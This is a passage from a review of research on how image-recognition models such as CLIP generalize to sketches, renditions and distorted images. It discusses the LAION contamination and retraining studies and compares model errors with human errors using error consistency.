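On sketches, adding other styles to the training data raised accuracy by 10.6 points for CLIP and 12.4 for the label-trained network. Switching from labels to CLIP raised it by at most 4.5 points. CLIP was ahead on all five styles after training mostly on photographs, but behind on four of the five after training on several styles. Kempf and colleagues describe CLIP as slightly more robust overall and suggest that richer captions may be the reason. But they captioned the non-photographic images with templates containing the class name, which gave CLIP little more information than labels would have.

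This experiment also shows that diversity can help when the added styles are related to the test. Clip art was the most useful addition for recognizing sketches, while some other styles helped little or slightly lowered accuracy. That fits Nguyen and colleagues' finding that a data source can improve robustness to one shift and reduce it on another.

### Image-only training at larger scale

*Data or Language Supervision* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares CLIP with DINO, a self-supervised method that uses no text. Both were trained with the same vision transformer on the same 10 million web images, and a simple classifier was then trained on each model's features. CLIP scored 65.8% on ImageNet and 53.0% on ImageNetV2, and DINO scored 66.4% and 53.5%. Training on captions therefore did not make CLIP more robust to the shift between these two datasets, though it did make CLIP much better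 at telling similar things apart, such as car models (74.7% against 54.1%).

Liu and colleagues infer that the amount of data determines robustness, but their results don't establish this. The official DINO model, trained on only 1.28 million ImageNet images, scored 65.5% on ImageNetV2, well above their own DINO trained on 10 million web images. ImageNetV2 closely resembles ImageNet, which probably explains much of the difference. Nguyen and colleagues' six data sources were indistinguishable on ImageNetV2, but this is weak evidence about how they compare on sketches or unusual viewpoints.

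Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025) ran the largest matched comparison in *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*, training CLIP and an image-only method, DINOv2, on the same 2 billion web images with models of 1 to 7 billion parameters. CLIP largely stopped improving beyond 3 billion parameters, while the image-only models kept improving and overtook it in average accuracy on 16 sets of questions about images. They also beat a CLIP model on standard tests such as ImageNet classification. Image-only models trained on ImageNet instead of web images did worse and didn't improve with size. The results extend the case against captions to web-scale training, but Fan and colleagues designed the comparison around question answering, not robustness to distribution shift.

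### Where the objective and architecture still matter

Captions add little, but the choice of training objective can still matter. *CNS-Bench* (2025) compares vision transformers of the same size on shifts that grow gradually stronger. Pretraining on more labelled images helped, but self-supervised pretraining followed by fine-tuning helped more, even without additional images. In one comparison, accuracy fell by an average of 5 points for a masked autoencoder and 7 points for a transformer trained with labels. This agrees with the partial exception Fang and colleagues found.

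On the same benchmark, a diffusion model used as a classifier lost more accuracy, 10.6 points. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) reports the opposite pattern on a two-class task with face photographs, where networks can learn a misleading shortcut. A generative classifier trained from scratch had greater effective robustness than a ResNet-50 with ordinary training, and pretraining the ResNet-50 on 1.2 million ImageNet images did not significantly close the gap. A generative objective may help a model avoid a shortcut in its training data without helping it recognize an object in a new style or setting.

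Architecture can also change accuracy considerably when data is scarce. In Kempf and colleagues' experiments, a CLIP model with a ResNet-50, which is a CNN, scored 31.8% on sketches after training on several other styles, compared with 15.2% and 8.2% for two transformers. Adding styles helped all three, but the transformers started from a much lower level. The CNN did better with these small datasets, but Geirhos and colleagues saw the reverse when they compared CLIP's two versions at 400 million images.

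*CLIMP* (2026) tests Mamba, a newer alternative to the transformer that processes an image's patches in sequence while updating a running summary. Trained with CLIP's method, the best Mamba model averaged 35.2% on five ImageNet variants, two points above the best transformer. The paper also argues that architecture can matter more than data, because on one variant, ImageNet-O, its models beat a CLIP model trained on 167 times as many images. But ImageNet-O contains objects outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes and was designed to test whether a model can detect unfamiliar objects, so it is poor evidence about recognizing familiar objects in unusual images.

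Choosing training images more carefully has produced larger gains. *Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training* (2026) describes a method that changes which images a CLIP model sees during training. On LAION's 400-million-image dataset, it raised average accuracy on six robustness tests by 4.6% over random sampling. Even with twice as many training samples, it fell 0.4% short of CLIP trained in full. On another web dataset, the method beat three fully trained CLIP-type models while using 3% of the computing time. These gains are in raw accuracy, so they could reflect better image recognition in general as well as greater effective robustness.

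## Retraining CLIP with look-alike images and styles removed

Fang and colleagues traced CLIP's robustness to its training images, but they could not tell which property of those images mattered. Web collections might contain many of the test images, or images very like them. LAION-C addresses this concern with new distortions. Two other studies kept the old tests, removed suspect images from LAION and retrained CLIP from scratch.

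The two studies, by overlapping teams led by Prasanna Mayilvahanan, reached conclusions that seem to conflict. The 2023 study concluded that similarity between training and test images explains only a small part of CLIP's performance, while the 2024 study concluded that CLIP does well on drawings and paintings largely because it trained on them.

The teams had removed different kinds of contamination. Sample contamination means that the training data contains copies or near-copies of test images. Domain contamination means that it contains images in the same style as the test images, whatever they show. If a test contains a sketch of a dog, a web shop's image of a T-shirt printed with that sketch is sample contamination when it appears in the training data, while a sketch of a teapot is only domain contamination.

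### Removing look-alikes

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, began with LAION's 400-million-image dataset, which they thinned to about 200 million by dropping images that closely resembled one another. To measure how alike two pictures are, they passed both through an existing CLIP model and took the cosine of the angle between the resulting vectors. If $z(x)$ is the vector of image $x$, the similarity is

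$$s(x,y)=\frac{z(x)\cdot z(y)}{\lVert z(x)\rVert\,\lVert z(y)\rVert}.$$

Two identical pictures have a similarity score of 1. CLIP's vectors reflect both what a picture shows and how it looks, so a sketch of a dog tends to be closest to other sketches of dogs.

CLIP recognized more of the test sketches when LAION contained similar images. It recognized about 35% of the sketches whose nearest LAION image had a similarity of 0.38, and up to 69% of those with an almost exact copy. This correlation doesn't show that the copies helped, because a sketch with many near-copies online probably shows a common object drawn in a conventional way. Only 3.1% of the test sketches had a near-duplicate in LAION, so even if memorization explained every correct answer on those sketches, it would add only about two percentage points to CLIP's accuracy.

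The team therefore removed much more than copies. They used ImageNet to decide how similar is too similar:

1. For each test image $t$, find the most similar image in ImageNet's training set, and call that similarity $r_t$.
2. Remove every LAION image $x$ for which $s(t,x)>r_t$.
3. After doing this for all test images, add ImageNet's training images to what remains, with captions such as "a photo of a dog".
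4. Train a new CLIP model on the result.

Suppose the ImageNet picture closest to a test sketch of a dog has a similarity of 0.6 to it. A LAION sketch of a similar dog at 0.7 is removed, while a sketch of a cat at 0.5 stays unless it is too close to another test image. After this filtering, each test image is exactly as far from its nearest training image as it would be if the network were trained only on ImageNet.

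For ImageNet-Sketch, a test set of 50,889 drawings, the rule removed 8.3 million images, or about 164 per drawing. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Training data | Images removed | ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION and ImageNet | none | 68.66 | 50.21 | 72.90 | 43.99 |
| Without look-alikes of ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 68.34 | 44.78 | 69.35 | 44.12 |
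| Without look-alikes of ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 68.71 | 46.92 | 69.48 | 45.08 |
| Without look-alikes of six test sets | 12.4 million | 68.05 | 44.12 | 67.88 | 44.39 |

Removing the look-alikes lowered accuracy on sketches from 50.21% to 44.78%. Mayilvahanan and colleagues used the usual relationship between accuracy on ordinary and shifted images to estimate that an ImageNet-trained model with the same ImageNet accuracy would score about 14% on sketches. The original model scored about 36 points above that estimate, so the removal erased about 5 points of its lead. The smaller dataset can't account for much of this loss, since the rule removed only 4% of the images and accuracy on ordinary photographs hardly changed.

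For each of the four tests made up of photographs, including ObjectNet, fewer than 400,000 images met the rule for removal, and removing them changed accuracy on that test by at most 0.4 points. Look-alikes therefore contribute almost nothing to CLIP's results on unusual photographs.

The team pointed out that the rule left many sketches in the training data. They did not try to remove them all, because that would have required a nearly perfect classifier and a clear definition of a sketch. For instance, it wasn't obvious whether a tattoo or a small drawing on an object in a photograph should count.

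### Removing the whole style

A year later, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues built such a classifier for *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024). They sorted images by texture. Images that keep the fine texture of real surfaces, mostly photographs, count as natural. Images with flat or simplified texture, such as sketches, paintings and clip art, count as renditions. Mixed cases, like a tattoo on a clearly visible hand or back, count as ambiguous.

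One of the researchers labelled 19,000 random LAION images by these rules, at 750 to 1,000 an hour. Two colleagues relabelled 3,000 of them, and the majority label matched the first label 93% of the time. The team then trained classifiers on 13,000 of the labelled images and chose one for photographs and another for renditions. Both start from a CLIP model.

To keep the two groups clean, the team set the classifiers' confidence threshold so that 98% of the accepted images in a validation set had the right label. At this threshold, the classifiers missed most of the relevant images, finding 41% of the photographs and 35% of the renditions in the validation set. From all 200 million images, they selected 57 million photographs, called LAION-Natural, and 16 million renditions, called LAION-Rendition. The remaining 64% went into neither set.

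Renditions therefore make up at least 7.9% of the LAION subset, compared with at least 0.4% of ImageNet. The true share in the LAION subset is probably much higher. The classifiers' estimate rises to 13.9% with ordinary confidence thresholds, and about 26% of the 19,000 images labelled by hand were renditions.

The team also ran the strict classifiers on the 2023 study's training data, using the version with look-alikes of all six test sets removed. At least 6.4% of the images, about 12 million, were renditions. The earlier rule had removed only about a quarter of the renditions that the strict classifier could find.

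### What CLIP lost, and what brought it back

The 2024 team trained one CLIP model on LAION-Natural and another on a random LAION sample of the same size. They also made mixed datasets by replacing some of LAION-Natural's photographs with renditions. All four training sets in the table have about 57 million images. The scores are average accuracies on five photograph tests and seven rendition tests, which the team had also cleaned with the classifiers.

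| Training images | Photograph tests | Rendition tests |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only (LAION-Natural) | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random LAION images | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| 44 million photographs, 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| 41 million photographs, 16 million renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |

When trained without renditions (drawings, paintings and similar images), CLIP lost more than half its accuracy on them. On the original, uncleaned tests, it scored 22.0%, compared with 40.7% for the model trained with renditions. Adding more photographs did not close the gap. At training-set sizes from 4 million to 57 million images, the photograph-only model scored about 0.4 times as much as its counterpart on most rendition tests.

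Replacing 13 million photographs with renditions restored all the lost accuracy and lowered accuracy on photographs by less than one point. This makes the result much more convincing, because filtering for clean photographs had also removed many ambiguous images, which could have explained why the random LAION sample scored better than LAION-Natural. The mixed datasets also lack those images, yet they did at least as well as the random sample.

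LAION-Natural and LAION-Rendition may also differ in the objects they show, which Mayilvahanan and colleagues did not control for. But this difference is unlikely to explain a loss of 22 points. The rendition and photograph tests share most of their classes, so if training only on photographs had kept CLIP from learning the objects in the rendition tests, its scores on photographs should have fallen too, and they did not.

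CLIP learned something about drawings from photographs. A score of 17.8% is far above chance, since the tests have between 200 and about 1,000 classes. The more photographs a model had trained on, the fewer renditions it needed to reach a given accuracy on rendition tests. However, adding renditions improved accuracy much more efficiently than adding photographs.

The 2024 paper calls the out-of-distribution generalization of web-trained models an illusion, which is fair for renditions but not for new photographs. On renditions, the photograph-only models had little more effective robustness than ImageNet-trained networks. On the new photographs in ImageNetV2, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, CLIP trained on LAION-Natural had about the same effective robustness as CLIP trained on ordinary LAION images, so any robustness CLIP gains there does not come from having seen drawings.

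### Recognizing a new object in a familiar style

The two studies are consistent. CLIP needs few or no near-copies of the test sketches, but it needs many renditions. After the pruning in the 2023 study, the training set still contained at least 12 million renditions, and CLIP still recognized 45% of the sketches. It may have learned what dogs look like mainly from photographs, learned from other drawings how lines represent objects, and combined the two.

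The 2023 study can't establish this, because its rule did not remove every sketch of a dog. A sketch of a dog in an unusual pose might have stayed in because it was less similar to the test sketches than some ImageNet picture was. Kempf and colleagues tested the idea directly by controlling which objects appeared in which style. All the models in the table trained on photographs of the tested objects, and three also trained on clip art, paintings and other non-sketch images of them.

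| Added to the photographs | Accuracy on sketches |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 19.5% |
| Sketches of other objects | 27.1% |
| Other styles | 30.1% |
| Other styles and sketches of other objects | 36.9% |
| Other styles and sketches of all objects, including those tested | 44.3% |

Training on everything, including sketches of the tested objects, raised accuracy by about 25 points. CLIP gained 17 of those points, or 70%, without seeing any of the tested objects as sketches. So it can recognize an object in a style it has seen only on other objects, though not as well as when it has seen that object in that style. These models trained on far fewer images than LAION contains, and nobody has shown that the proportion stays the same at web scale.

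The results depended heavily on which other objects the sketches showed. For the results in the table, the sketches of other objects showed things that were not possible answers in the test. Kempf and colleagues had first used sketches of objects that were possible answers, and the model trained on other styles then scored 28.1%, slightly worse than with no sketches. It had apparently learned another shortcut, that anything drawn as a sketch must be one of the objects it had seen in sketches.

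The models did very poorly on quick doodles drawn in a few strokes. A model trained on doodles of some objects recognized 50.7% of new doodles of those objects, but only 1.7% of doodles of other objects. Inside the network, the features that doodles activated overlapped less with those for other styles. Kempf and colleagues think the model had learned doodles as a separate skill, so it couldn't use what it had learned from photographs of dogs to recognize a doodle of one.

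CLIP is better at combining objects with each other. Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, took pictures from two standard collections and selected those whose objects never all appeared together in a model's training data. When searching for an image from its caption, CLIP did about as well on these as on familiar combinations. How well it did depended on how often each object had occurred by itself. For a picture with objects $o_1,\dots,o_n$, the best guide was the geometric mean of their frequencies,

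$$f_{\text{avg}}=\bigl(f(o_1)\,f(o_2)\cdots f(o_n)\bigr)^{1/n},$$

so one rare object lowers the expected score even if the rest are common. The test counts a group of three objects as new even when the model has seen every pair, which makes it easier than it sounds. It also covers only objects. Wiedemer and colleagues expect similar results for combinations of texture and shape, but the doodles are a reason for caution about styles.

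Adding more images of the same combinations doesn't seem to solve the problem. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) varied the amount and variety of training data separately and found that variety drives success on new combinations. *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (November 2026) reports the same for image generators. In its small experiments, with up to 15,000 images, covering more combinations of colour and shape helped more than adding examples of each. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh also tested pretrained CLIP and DINO models, which did better than chance but far from perfectly.

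### Having seen a style and having learned it

*Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (Teterwak, Saito and colleagues, 2024) retested the link between similarity and accuracy in a different way, using CLIP models that other researchers had fine-tuned on several styles to recognize images in another style. For these models, similarity to the nearest LAION image predicted accuracy only weakly. A much better predictor was how close CLIP had placed the image to the text of its correct label before fine-tuning. Accuracy was almost zero for images far from their label and nearly perfect for images close to it.

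Seeing a similar picture is evidently not enough if the model never connected it with the right word. But an image's closeness to the correct label is nearly the same thing as CLIP already recognizing the image, so this closeness would be expected to predict accuracy. It also doesn't show whether CLIP learned to recognize the image from others in the same style or by generalizing from photographs. Teterwak and colleagues make no claim about how the connection arose.

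*Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) offers weaker support for domain contamination. It reports that, across 33 datasets, fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet reduced accuracy more on those less like ImageNet. The paper treats this as consistent with the 2024 study. However, fine-tuning on photographs can make a network forget other things it had learned, regardless of how it learned them.

None of these follow-ups removes a whole style at the scale of current models. The 2024 team argues that its findings should hold for larger datasets because the loss was stable over a fourteenfold range of sizes. That seems reasonable for CLIP, but outsiders can't repeat the experiment on chat models, whose training data is private.

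### People have seen drawings too

The students who classified sketches in the 2021 comparison had presumably grown up with picture books, cartoons and road signs. If familiarity with a style gives web-trained models an unfair advantage, it gives people one too.

This shared exposure makes it harder to claim that people generalize to new styles and machines don't. CLIP trained on LAION-Natural shows roughly what a machine can do with drawings after learning almost entirely from photographs. A comparable human test would need people who have seen few or no pictures.

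Hochberg and Brooks (1962), in *Pictorial Recognition as an Unlearned Ability*, studied a boy whose parents taught him words using only toys and other solid objects. They kept pictures away from him as far as they could and never named a picture in his hearing. At 19 months he was shown 21 pictures, and he nearly always saw a line drawing of an object before a photograph of it. He named outline drawings of familiar things such as a car and a shoe. Two judges who heard only recordings of his answers could tell what many of the drawings showed, far more often than expected by chance.

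This evidence comes from only one child, and he was not completely shielded from pictures. There were billboards along the roads, a Japanese print on a wall at home and a picture of babies on his high chair, and he had come across picture books by accident a few times. In the terms of the CLIP studies, his visual experience had slight domain contamination but no captions. *The Spatiotemporal Neural Dynamics of Object Recognition* cites evidence that infants recognize line drawings within a few months of birth, when they too have had little time to practice.

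Studies of adults from communities with few pictures are less clear. *Pictorial Perception and Culture* (Deregowski, 1972) collects missionaries' reports from Africa. In some reports, people had to piece a drawing together feature by feature, while in others they recognized a projected image of an elephant at once and fled. In a more systematic test, adults from a remote village could usually match a picture of a lion to the right toy animal, but chose at random for a kangaroo, which they did not know. Deregowski concluded that complete failure to understand pictures probably occurs only in extremely isolated groups, but that people often have to learn to see depth in pictures.

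Together, these findings suggest that people can recognize simple drawings of familiar objects with very little exposure to drawings. CLIP had far more exposure. The random sample of 57 million LAION images contained at least 4.5 million renditions. Seeing each of them once, at one per minute for sixteen hours a day, would take a person almost thirteen years. Still, the boy's handful of correct answers is not comparable to CLIP's 17.8%, because he had to recognize a few favourite objects, whereas CLIP had to choose among hundreds of classes, and some of its tests included doodles and infographics.

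Hertzmann (2020), in *Why Do Line Drawings Work?*, proposes that people may understand a basic line drawing by reading it as a realistic image of a matte white object lit from the viewer's own position. The two look alike because surfaces that curve away from such a light turn dark along the outline. People would then be using the same abilities that let them cope with strange materials and lighting. In *The Role of Edges in Line Drawing Perception* (2021), Hertzmann extends the argument to machines, arguing that any system that can understand real images ought to understand line drawings as well.

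In an informal test, Hertzmann gave drawings to a network that had learned to estimate depth only from photographs and film. Its estimates were plausible for some street scenes and interiors but poor for many other drawings. CLIP's results after training on LAION-Natural are similarly mixed. If Hertzmann is right, the low scores on renditions mean that 57 million photographs did not teach CLIP to understand objects in photographs the way people do. It may have relied instead on textures and other details that drawings leave out. The 2024 team also suspects shortcuts of this kind but did not test for them.

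Contamination with drawings has little bearing on the claim that models have overtaken people, because the best models of 2021 were still behind people on sketches, even with any help they had from web drawings. Stylized images are a possible exception, because models led there and may have learned from paintings. Most of the other shifts on which models led were noise, changes of contrast and similar distortions, and the 2024 study provides little evidence about those. Its labelling rules count a blurry or grainy photograph as natural as long as the texture survives, so LAION-Natural probably contains many of them. To find out how much these photographs help models, researchers would have to filter out blur and noise as thoroughly as the 2024 team filtered out drawings, then retrain CLIP.

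## Whether models and people fail on the same images

A model and a person can have the same accuracy without recognizing the same images. If each gets 95 of 100 right, they may both fail on the same five, or the model may fail on five that the person finds easy. Equal accuracy therefore can't show that a model recognizes objects the way people do. Comparing mistakes image by image gives better evidence. On the seventeen laboratory datasets, people's mistakes still resemble other people's more than any model's do, and the most accurate models often don't make the most human-like mistakes.

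### Correcting for agreement by chance

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed a measure called error consistency. It applies Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement between two raters, to the question of whether each answer was right or wrong. Suppose two observers get shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of the images right, and their mistakes are unrelated. The share of images on which both are right or both are wrong should then be

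$$c_{\text{exp}}=p_1p_2+(1-p_1)(1-p_2).$$

If $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share on which this actually happens, error consistency is

$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

A value of 0 means the observers agree no more than chance would predict, 1 means they fail on exactly the same images, and negative values mean they tend to fail on different ones.

If a person gets 80 of 100 images right and a model gets 70 right, they would be expected to agree on 62 by chance, with both right on 56 and both wrong on 6. If they actually agree on 72, error consistency is (0.72 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62), or about 0.26. Both are then right on 61 images and both wrong on 11, while only the person is right on 19 and only the model is right on 9.

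Klein and colleagues proved that when both observers are equally accurate, a value of 0.26 is what would result if one observer copied the other's result, right or wrong, on 26% of the images and answered independently on the rest.

High error consistency doesn't prove that two observers work in the same way. Geirhos and colleagues compare this to two sorting programs that use different procedures but always return the same list. Low error consistency is better evidence that two observers work differently, but it can also result from a difference in accuracy. In the example above, the ten-point difference means the person and the model must disagree on at least 10 images, so error consistency can't exceed 0.74. If the person were 50% accurate and the model 90%, the limit would be 0.2. If the model never made a mistake, error consistency would be 0, however accurate the person was.

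### Networks trained on ImageNet

In 2020, Geirhos and colleagues compared sixteen ImageNet-trained CNNs with people on cue-conflict images, edge drawings and silhouettes. On the cue-conflict images, pairs of people had an average error consistency of 0.331. The average between ResNet-50 and people was only 0.068, slightly below the 0.080 for AlexNet, a network from 2012. Networks with higher ImageNet accuracy made more human-like mistakes on silhouettes, but not on cue-conflict images or edge drawings.

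In all three experiments, the networks' errors were even more consistent with each other than people's were. One of the closest pairs was ResNet-50 and CORnet-S, which has feedback connections and was modelled on the primate visual system. On cue-conflict images, CORnet-S had an error consistency of 0.711 with ResNet-50 and 0.066 with people. Feedback, which is often proposed as what ordinary networks lack, therefore made little difference here to which images the network got wrong.

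### The 2021 models

A year later, Geirhos and colleagues used the same measure on all seventeen datasets. They calculated error consistency between each model and each observer at every distortion level, then averaged over observers, levels and datasets. "Raw agreement" in the table is the share of images on which model and observer were both right or both wrong, not corrected for chance.

| Model | OOD accuracy | Raw agreement with people | Error consistency with people |
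|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 70.8% | 75.8% | 0.281 |
| BiT-M ResNet-101 | 67.2% | 73.3% | 0.252 |
| ResNet-50, strongest adversarial training | 50.1% | 64.9% | 0.240 |
| SWSL ResNeXt-101 | 69.8% | 75.2% | 0.237 |
| ResNet-50 | 55.9% | 66.5% | 0.208 |
| ViT-L (14M) | 73.3% | 74.4% | 0.206 |
| Noisy Student | 82.9% | 76.4% | 0.169 |

Noisy Student had the highest raw agreement with people of all 52 models, mainly because both it and they were usually right. Error consistency corrects for this, and on that measure Noisy Student scored higher than only seven models.

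Geirhos and colleagues plot people's error consistency with each other but don't give the number. Klein and colleagues estimate that it is roughly 0.2 higher than models' error consistency with people. Since most models scored around 0.2, the value for people is probably above 0.4. That is well short of 1, so people also differ a good deal in which images they get wrong.

Across the five ResNet-50s in the adversarial training comparison, error consistency with humans rose steadily from 0.178 to 0.240 as the training got stronger, even though the most strongly trained network was the least accurate. A change in training can therefore make a network's mistakes both more human-like and more frequent.

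### Why the datasets split into five and twelve

The averages combine two patterns. On sketches, silhouettes, edges, cue conflict and blur, more accurate models made mistakes that were more like people's, and accuracy predicted error consistency almost perfectly. On the other twelve datasets, error consistency did not improve with accuracy, and all models remained far from the human-to-human level.

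The most encouraging result was on sketches. Most of the 52 models formed one group with similar mistakes, whatever their architecture or training objective, and people formed another. CLIP and the SWSL models fell between the two groups. Geirhos and colleagues report that some of the models trained on more data were the first to agree more with people than with standard models.

The five datasets are also the ones on which people were more accurate than the models, which may partly explain the split. The highest error consistency a model can reach rises as its accuracy approaches people's and falls as its accuracy climbs above theirs. So if two models were equally similar to people in how they recognize objects, the one whose accuracy was closer to people's could still get the higher score.

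### Training data and architecture

Geirhos and colleagues suspected that models fail on the same images because they learn the same shortcuts from the same training data. If so, two networks with different architectures trained on ImageNet should agree more than two networks with the same architecture trained on different images. They tested this by comparing a standard ResNet-50 with four other networks. The table gives the error consistency of each pair.

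| ResNet-50 compared with | Sketches | Stylized | Edges | Silhouettes | Cue conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, another CNN | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| ResNet-50 trained on stylized images | 0.44 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| ViT-S, a transformer | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| BagNet-9, a network limited to small patches | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.44 |

On all five datasets, changing the training images reduced agreement more than replacing ResNet-50 with VGG-16 did, although the difference was small for silhouettes. Agreement was very low on stylized images partly because the two networks differed in accuracy, since only one had trained on such images. BagNet-9's results suggest that architecture matters when it prevents a network from learning what the others learn.

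A regression across the 52 models also found that training on more data than ImageNet was the strongest predictor of human-like errors (p = 3.4 × 10⁻⁵). Transformers had a smaller advantage (p = 0.019). Data size and training objective interacted (p = 0.006), but this appears to depend on CLIP alone, the only large-data model trained without ordinary labels or close substitutes for them. The regression explained about half of the variance. It has the same weaknesses as the one for accuracy, including transformers that probably had more training data than they were listed as having.

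Noisy Student is a clear exception to the effect of more training data. It was trained on 300 million images, but its mistakes were less human-like than those of an ordinary ResNet-50.

### Larger models and image generators

The three versions of ViT-22B best illustrate how accuracy and error consistency can diverge, because they share their pretraining. Jaini and colleagues list these models' scores alongside those of the image generators.

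| Model | OOD accuracy | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|
| Imagen | 71% | 0.309 |
| ViT-22B, 560 pixels | 64% | 0.281 |
| CLIP, 80 phrasings | 71% | 0.281 |
| Stable Diffusion | 69% | 0.264 |
| ViT-22B, 384 pixels | 80% | 0.258 |
| CLIP, one phrasing | 55% | 0.257 |
| Parti | 58% | 0.23 |
| ViT-22B, 224 pixels | 84% | 0.197 |

Among the three versions of ViT-22B, the more accurate ones made less human-like mistakes. Pretraining on four billion images therefore didn't by itself determine how human-like the errors were. CLIP's errors stayed about as human-like when Jaini and colleagues used one prompt phrasing instead of 80, although its accuracy fell by 16 points.

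Imagen had the highest error consistency with people of any model in the comparison, but Jaini and colleagues still describe a substantial gap between its score and the consistency between people. On cue-conflict images, the three generators' mistakes grouped with people's rather than with other models'. Imagen's small input size seems to explain most of its shape bias and could also make its mistakes more human-like, so its high score may not come from image generation itself.

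A high shape bias doesn't guarantee human-like mistakes either. Training a ResNet-50 with diffusion-style noise raised its error consistency from 0.21 to 0.24. Also adding the noise to the test images raised its shape bias further but lowered its error consistency to 0.18.

On LAION-C, Li and colleagues found error consistencies between 0 and 0.4 for different pairs of models and people, about the same range as for the older models and images. They conclude that newer models have become more accurate without becoming more human-like. But a score of 0.4 could be close to the level of agreement between people or far below it, and the data may not be enough to tell. The 11,400 human responses cover at most 9% of the 131,040 test images, and if no two observers saw the same image, agreement between people can't be calculated.

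### How precise the scores are

Each image counts only as right or wrong, so a few images can change a score noticeably. Most early studies reported error consistency without any margin of error. Klein and colleagues estimated one for the 2021 results by bootstrapping:

1. Draw a new set of trials at random from the original ones, allowing repeats, until it is as large as the original set.
2. Recalculate every model's error consistency from this set.
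3. Repeat this 10,000 times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of each model's scores.

People still agreed more with each other than with any model, so the gap between people and machines is unlikely to be due to chance. The ranking of models was less certain, because each model's range overlapped with those of its nearest neighbours. The average rank correlation (Kendall's $\tau$) between the original ranking and the recalculated ones was 0.88, which means that about 94% of model pairs kept their order. Large differences, such as CLIP's lead over Noisy Student, are therefore much more reliable than small ones, such as the 0.002 difference between ResNet-50 and ViT-L (14M).

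Klein and colleagues also examined Brain-Score, a public benchmark that ranks networks by how closely they resemble the brain and human behaviour, and which draws partly on the 2021 data. A transformer trained with CLIP's method ranked first on error consistency, but any of the top ten models could have been second. The researchers had to estimate the margins of error from simulated responses, because nobody had stored the models' answers to individual images.

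In a simulation with a true error consistency of 0.5, the 95% range was about 0.2 wide with 400 images. That is as large as the difference between people and machines in 2021, when each distortion level had 160 to 640 images. Averaging over many levels makes the overall scores far more precise, but a score on a single distortion can be far from the true value. Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 trials per observer or model and an accuracy of around 75%.

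Two people usually have similar accuracy on the same distorted images, while a model may be much more or less accurate. The highest possible error consistency is therefore often lower for a model and a person than for two people, which gives people a built-in advantage in these comparisons.

### Sorting distortions by how hard people find them

An average over all distortion levels combines pictures that people recognize easily with ones that are almost unrecognizable. The levels also aren't comparable across distortions, because blur and added noise are measured on different scales. Xu and colleagues therefore sorted the 2021 images by how much each distortion reduced human accuracy. They used 14 of the 17 datasets and tested 31 models, consisting of 13 CNNs, nine models they class as vision transformers and nine vision-language models, mostly versions of CLIP.

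They first converted each observer's accuracy $a$ at each level to log-odds, $l=\ln\frac{a}{1-a}$. The difficulty of a distortion level is then

$$\Delta=\frac{\bar l_{\text{distorted}}-\bar l_{\text{undistorted}}}{s_{\text{undistorted}}},$$

where the bars denote averages over observers, and $s$ is the standard deviation of the scores on undistorted images. Those scores had an average log-odds of 2.14, which corresponds to about 89% accuracy, and a standard deviation of 0.28. If every observer scored 70% at some level, the log-odds would be 0.85, and the level's score would be (0.85 − 2.14) / 0.28, or about −4.6. More negative scores mean harder images. Certain levels of blur, high-pass filtering and eidolon distortion turn out to be about equally hard for people, although they look nothing alike.

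Xu and colleagues then fitted a mixture of bell curves to the scores. Four curves gave the best balance between fit and simplicity, so they divided the distortion levels into four regimes.

| Regime | How well people recognize the images | How far people agree on their mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | About as well as undistorted images | Too few mistakes to tell much |
| Near-OOD | Moderately worse | They mostly fail on the same images |
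| Far-OOD | Much worse | Less, and mistakes depend more on the observer |
| Extreme-OOD | No better than guessing | Hardly at all |

The model ranking excludes the extreme regime because agreement with people who are guessing means little. The boundary between the near and far regimes is less natural than it appears in the table, because the far regime was spread out and contained few distortion levels.

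Difficulty also predicted which categories people confused. Their confusions were more alike between distortions of similar difficulty than between different strengths of the same distortion. When Xu and colleagues grouped the data by difficulty, the groups differed by 0.60 standard deviations, compared with 0.16 when they grouped by type of distortion. They caution that because people made few mistakes at mild levels, some of the similarity there could be due to chance.

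### Giving the same wrong answer

Error consistency does not depend on which wrong answer an observer gives. If a person calls a bear a dog and a model calls it an oven, this counts as agreement because both were wrong. Xu and colleagues therefore added a second measure, misclassification agreement, which is based on how often two observers gave the same wrong answer on the images they both got wrong, corrected for chance in the same way.

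At moderate difficulty, people often made the same wrong choice, which suggests that some distorted images look like a particular wrong category. For blur, high-pass filtering and low contrast, several models matched people's wrong choices almost as often as other people did. So when models and people get the same image wrong, they can choose the same wrong category, even though they fail on different images overall.

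To rank the models, Xu and colleagues averaged the two measures and divided the result by the same average for pairs of people. A value of 1 would mean a model agrees with people as much as people agree with each other. They calculated this ratio for one representative level of each distortion in each regime.

In the near regime, vision-language models and CNNs made errors more like people's than transformers did. In the far regime, vision-language models and transformers made more human-like errors than CNNs, whose error consistency with people fell almost to zero on strong blur and uniform noise. (The paper's introduction swaps CNNs and transformers, but its results and abstract agree on the order given here.) Vision-language models were the most consistently human-like across both regimes, but no model matched people's errors as closely as people matched each other's in either one.

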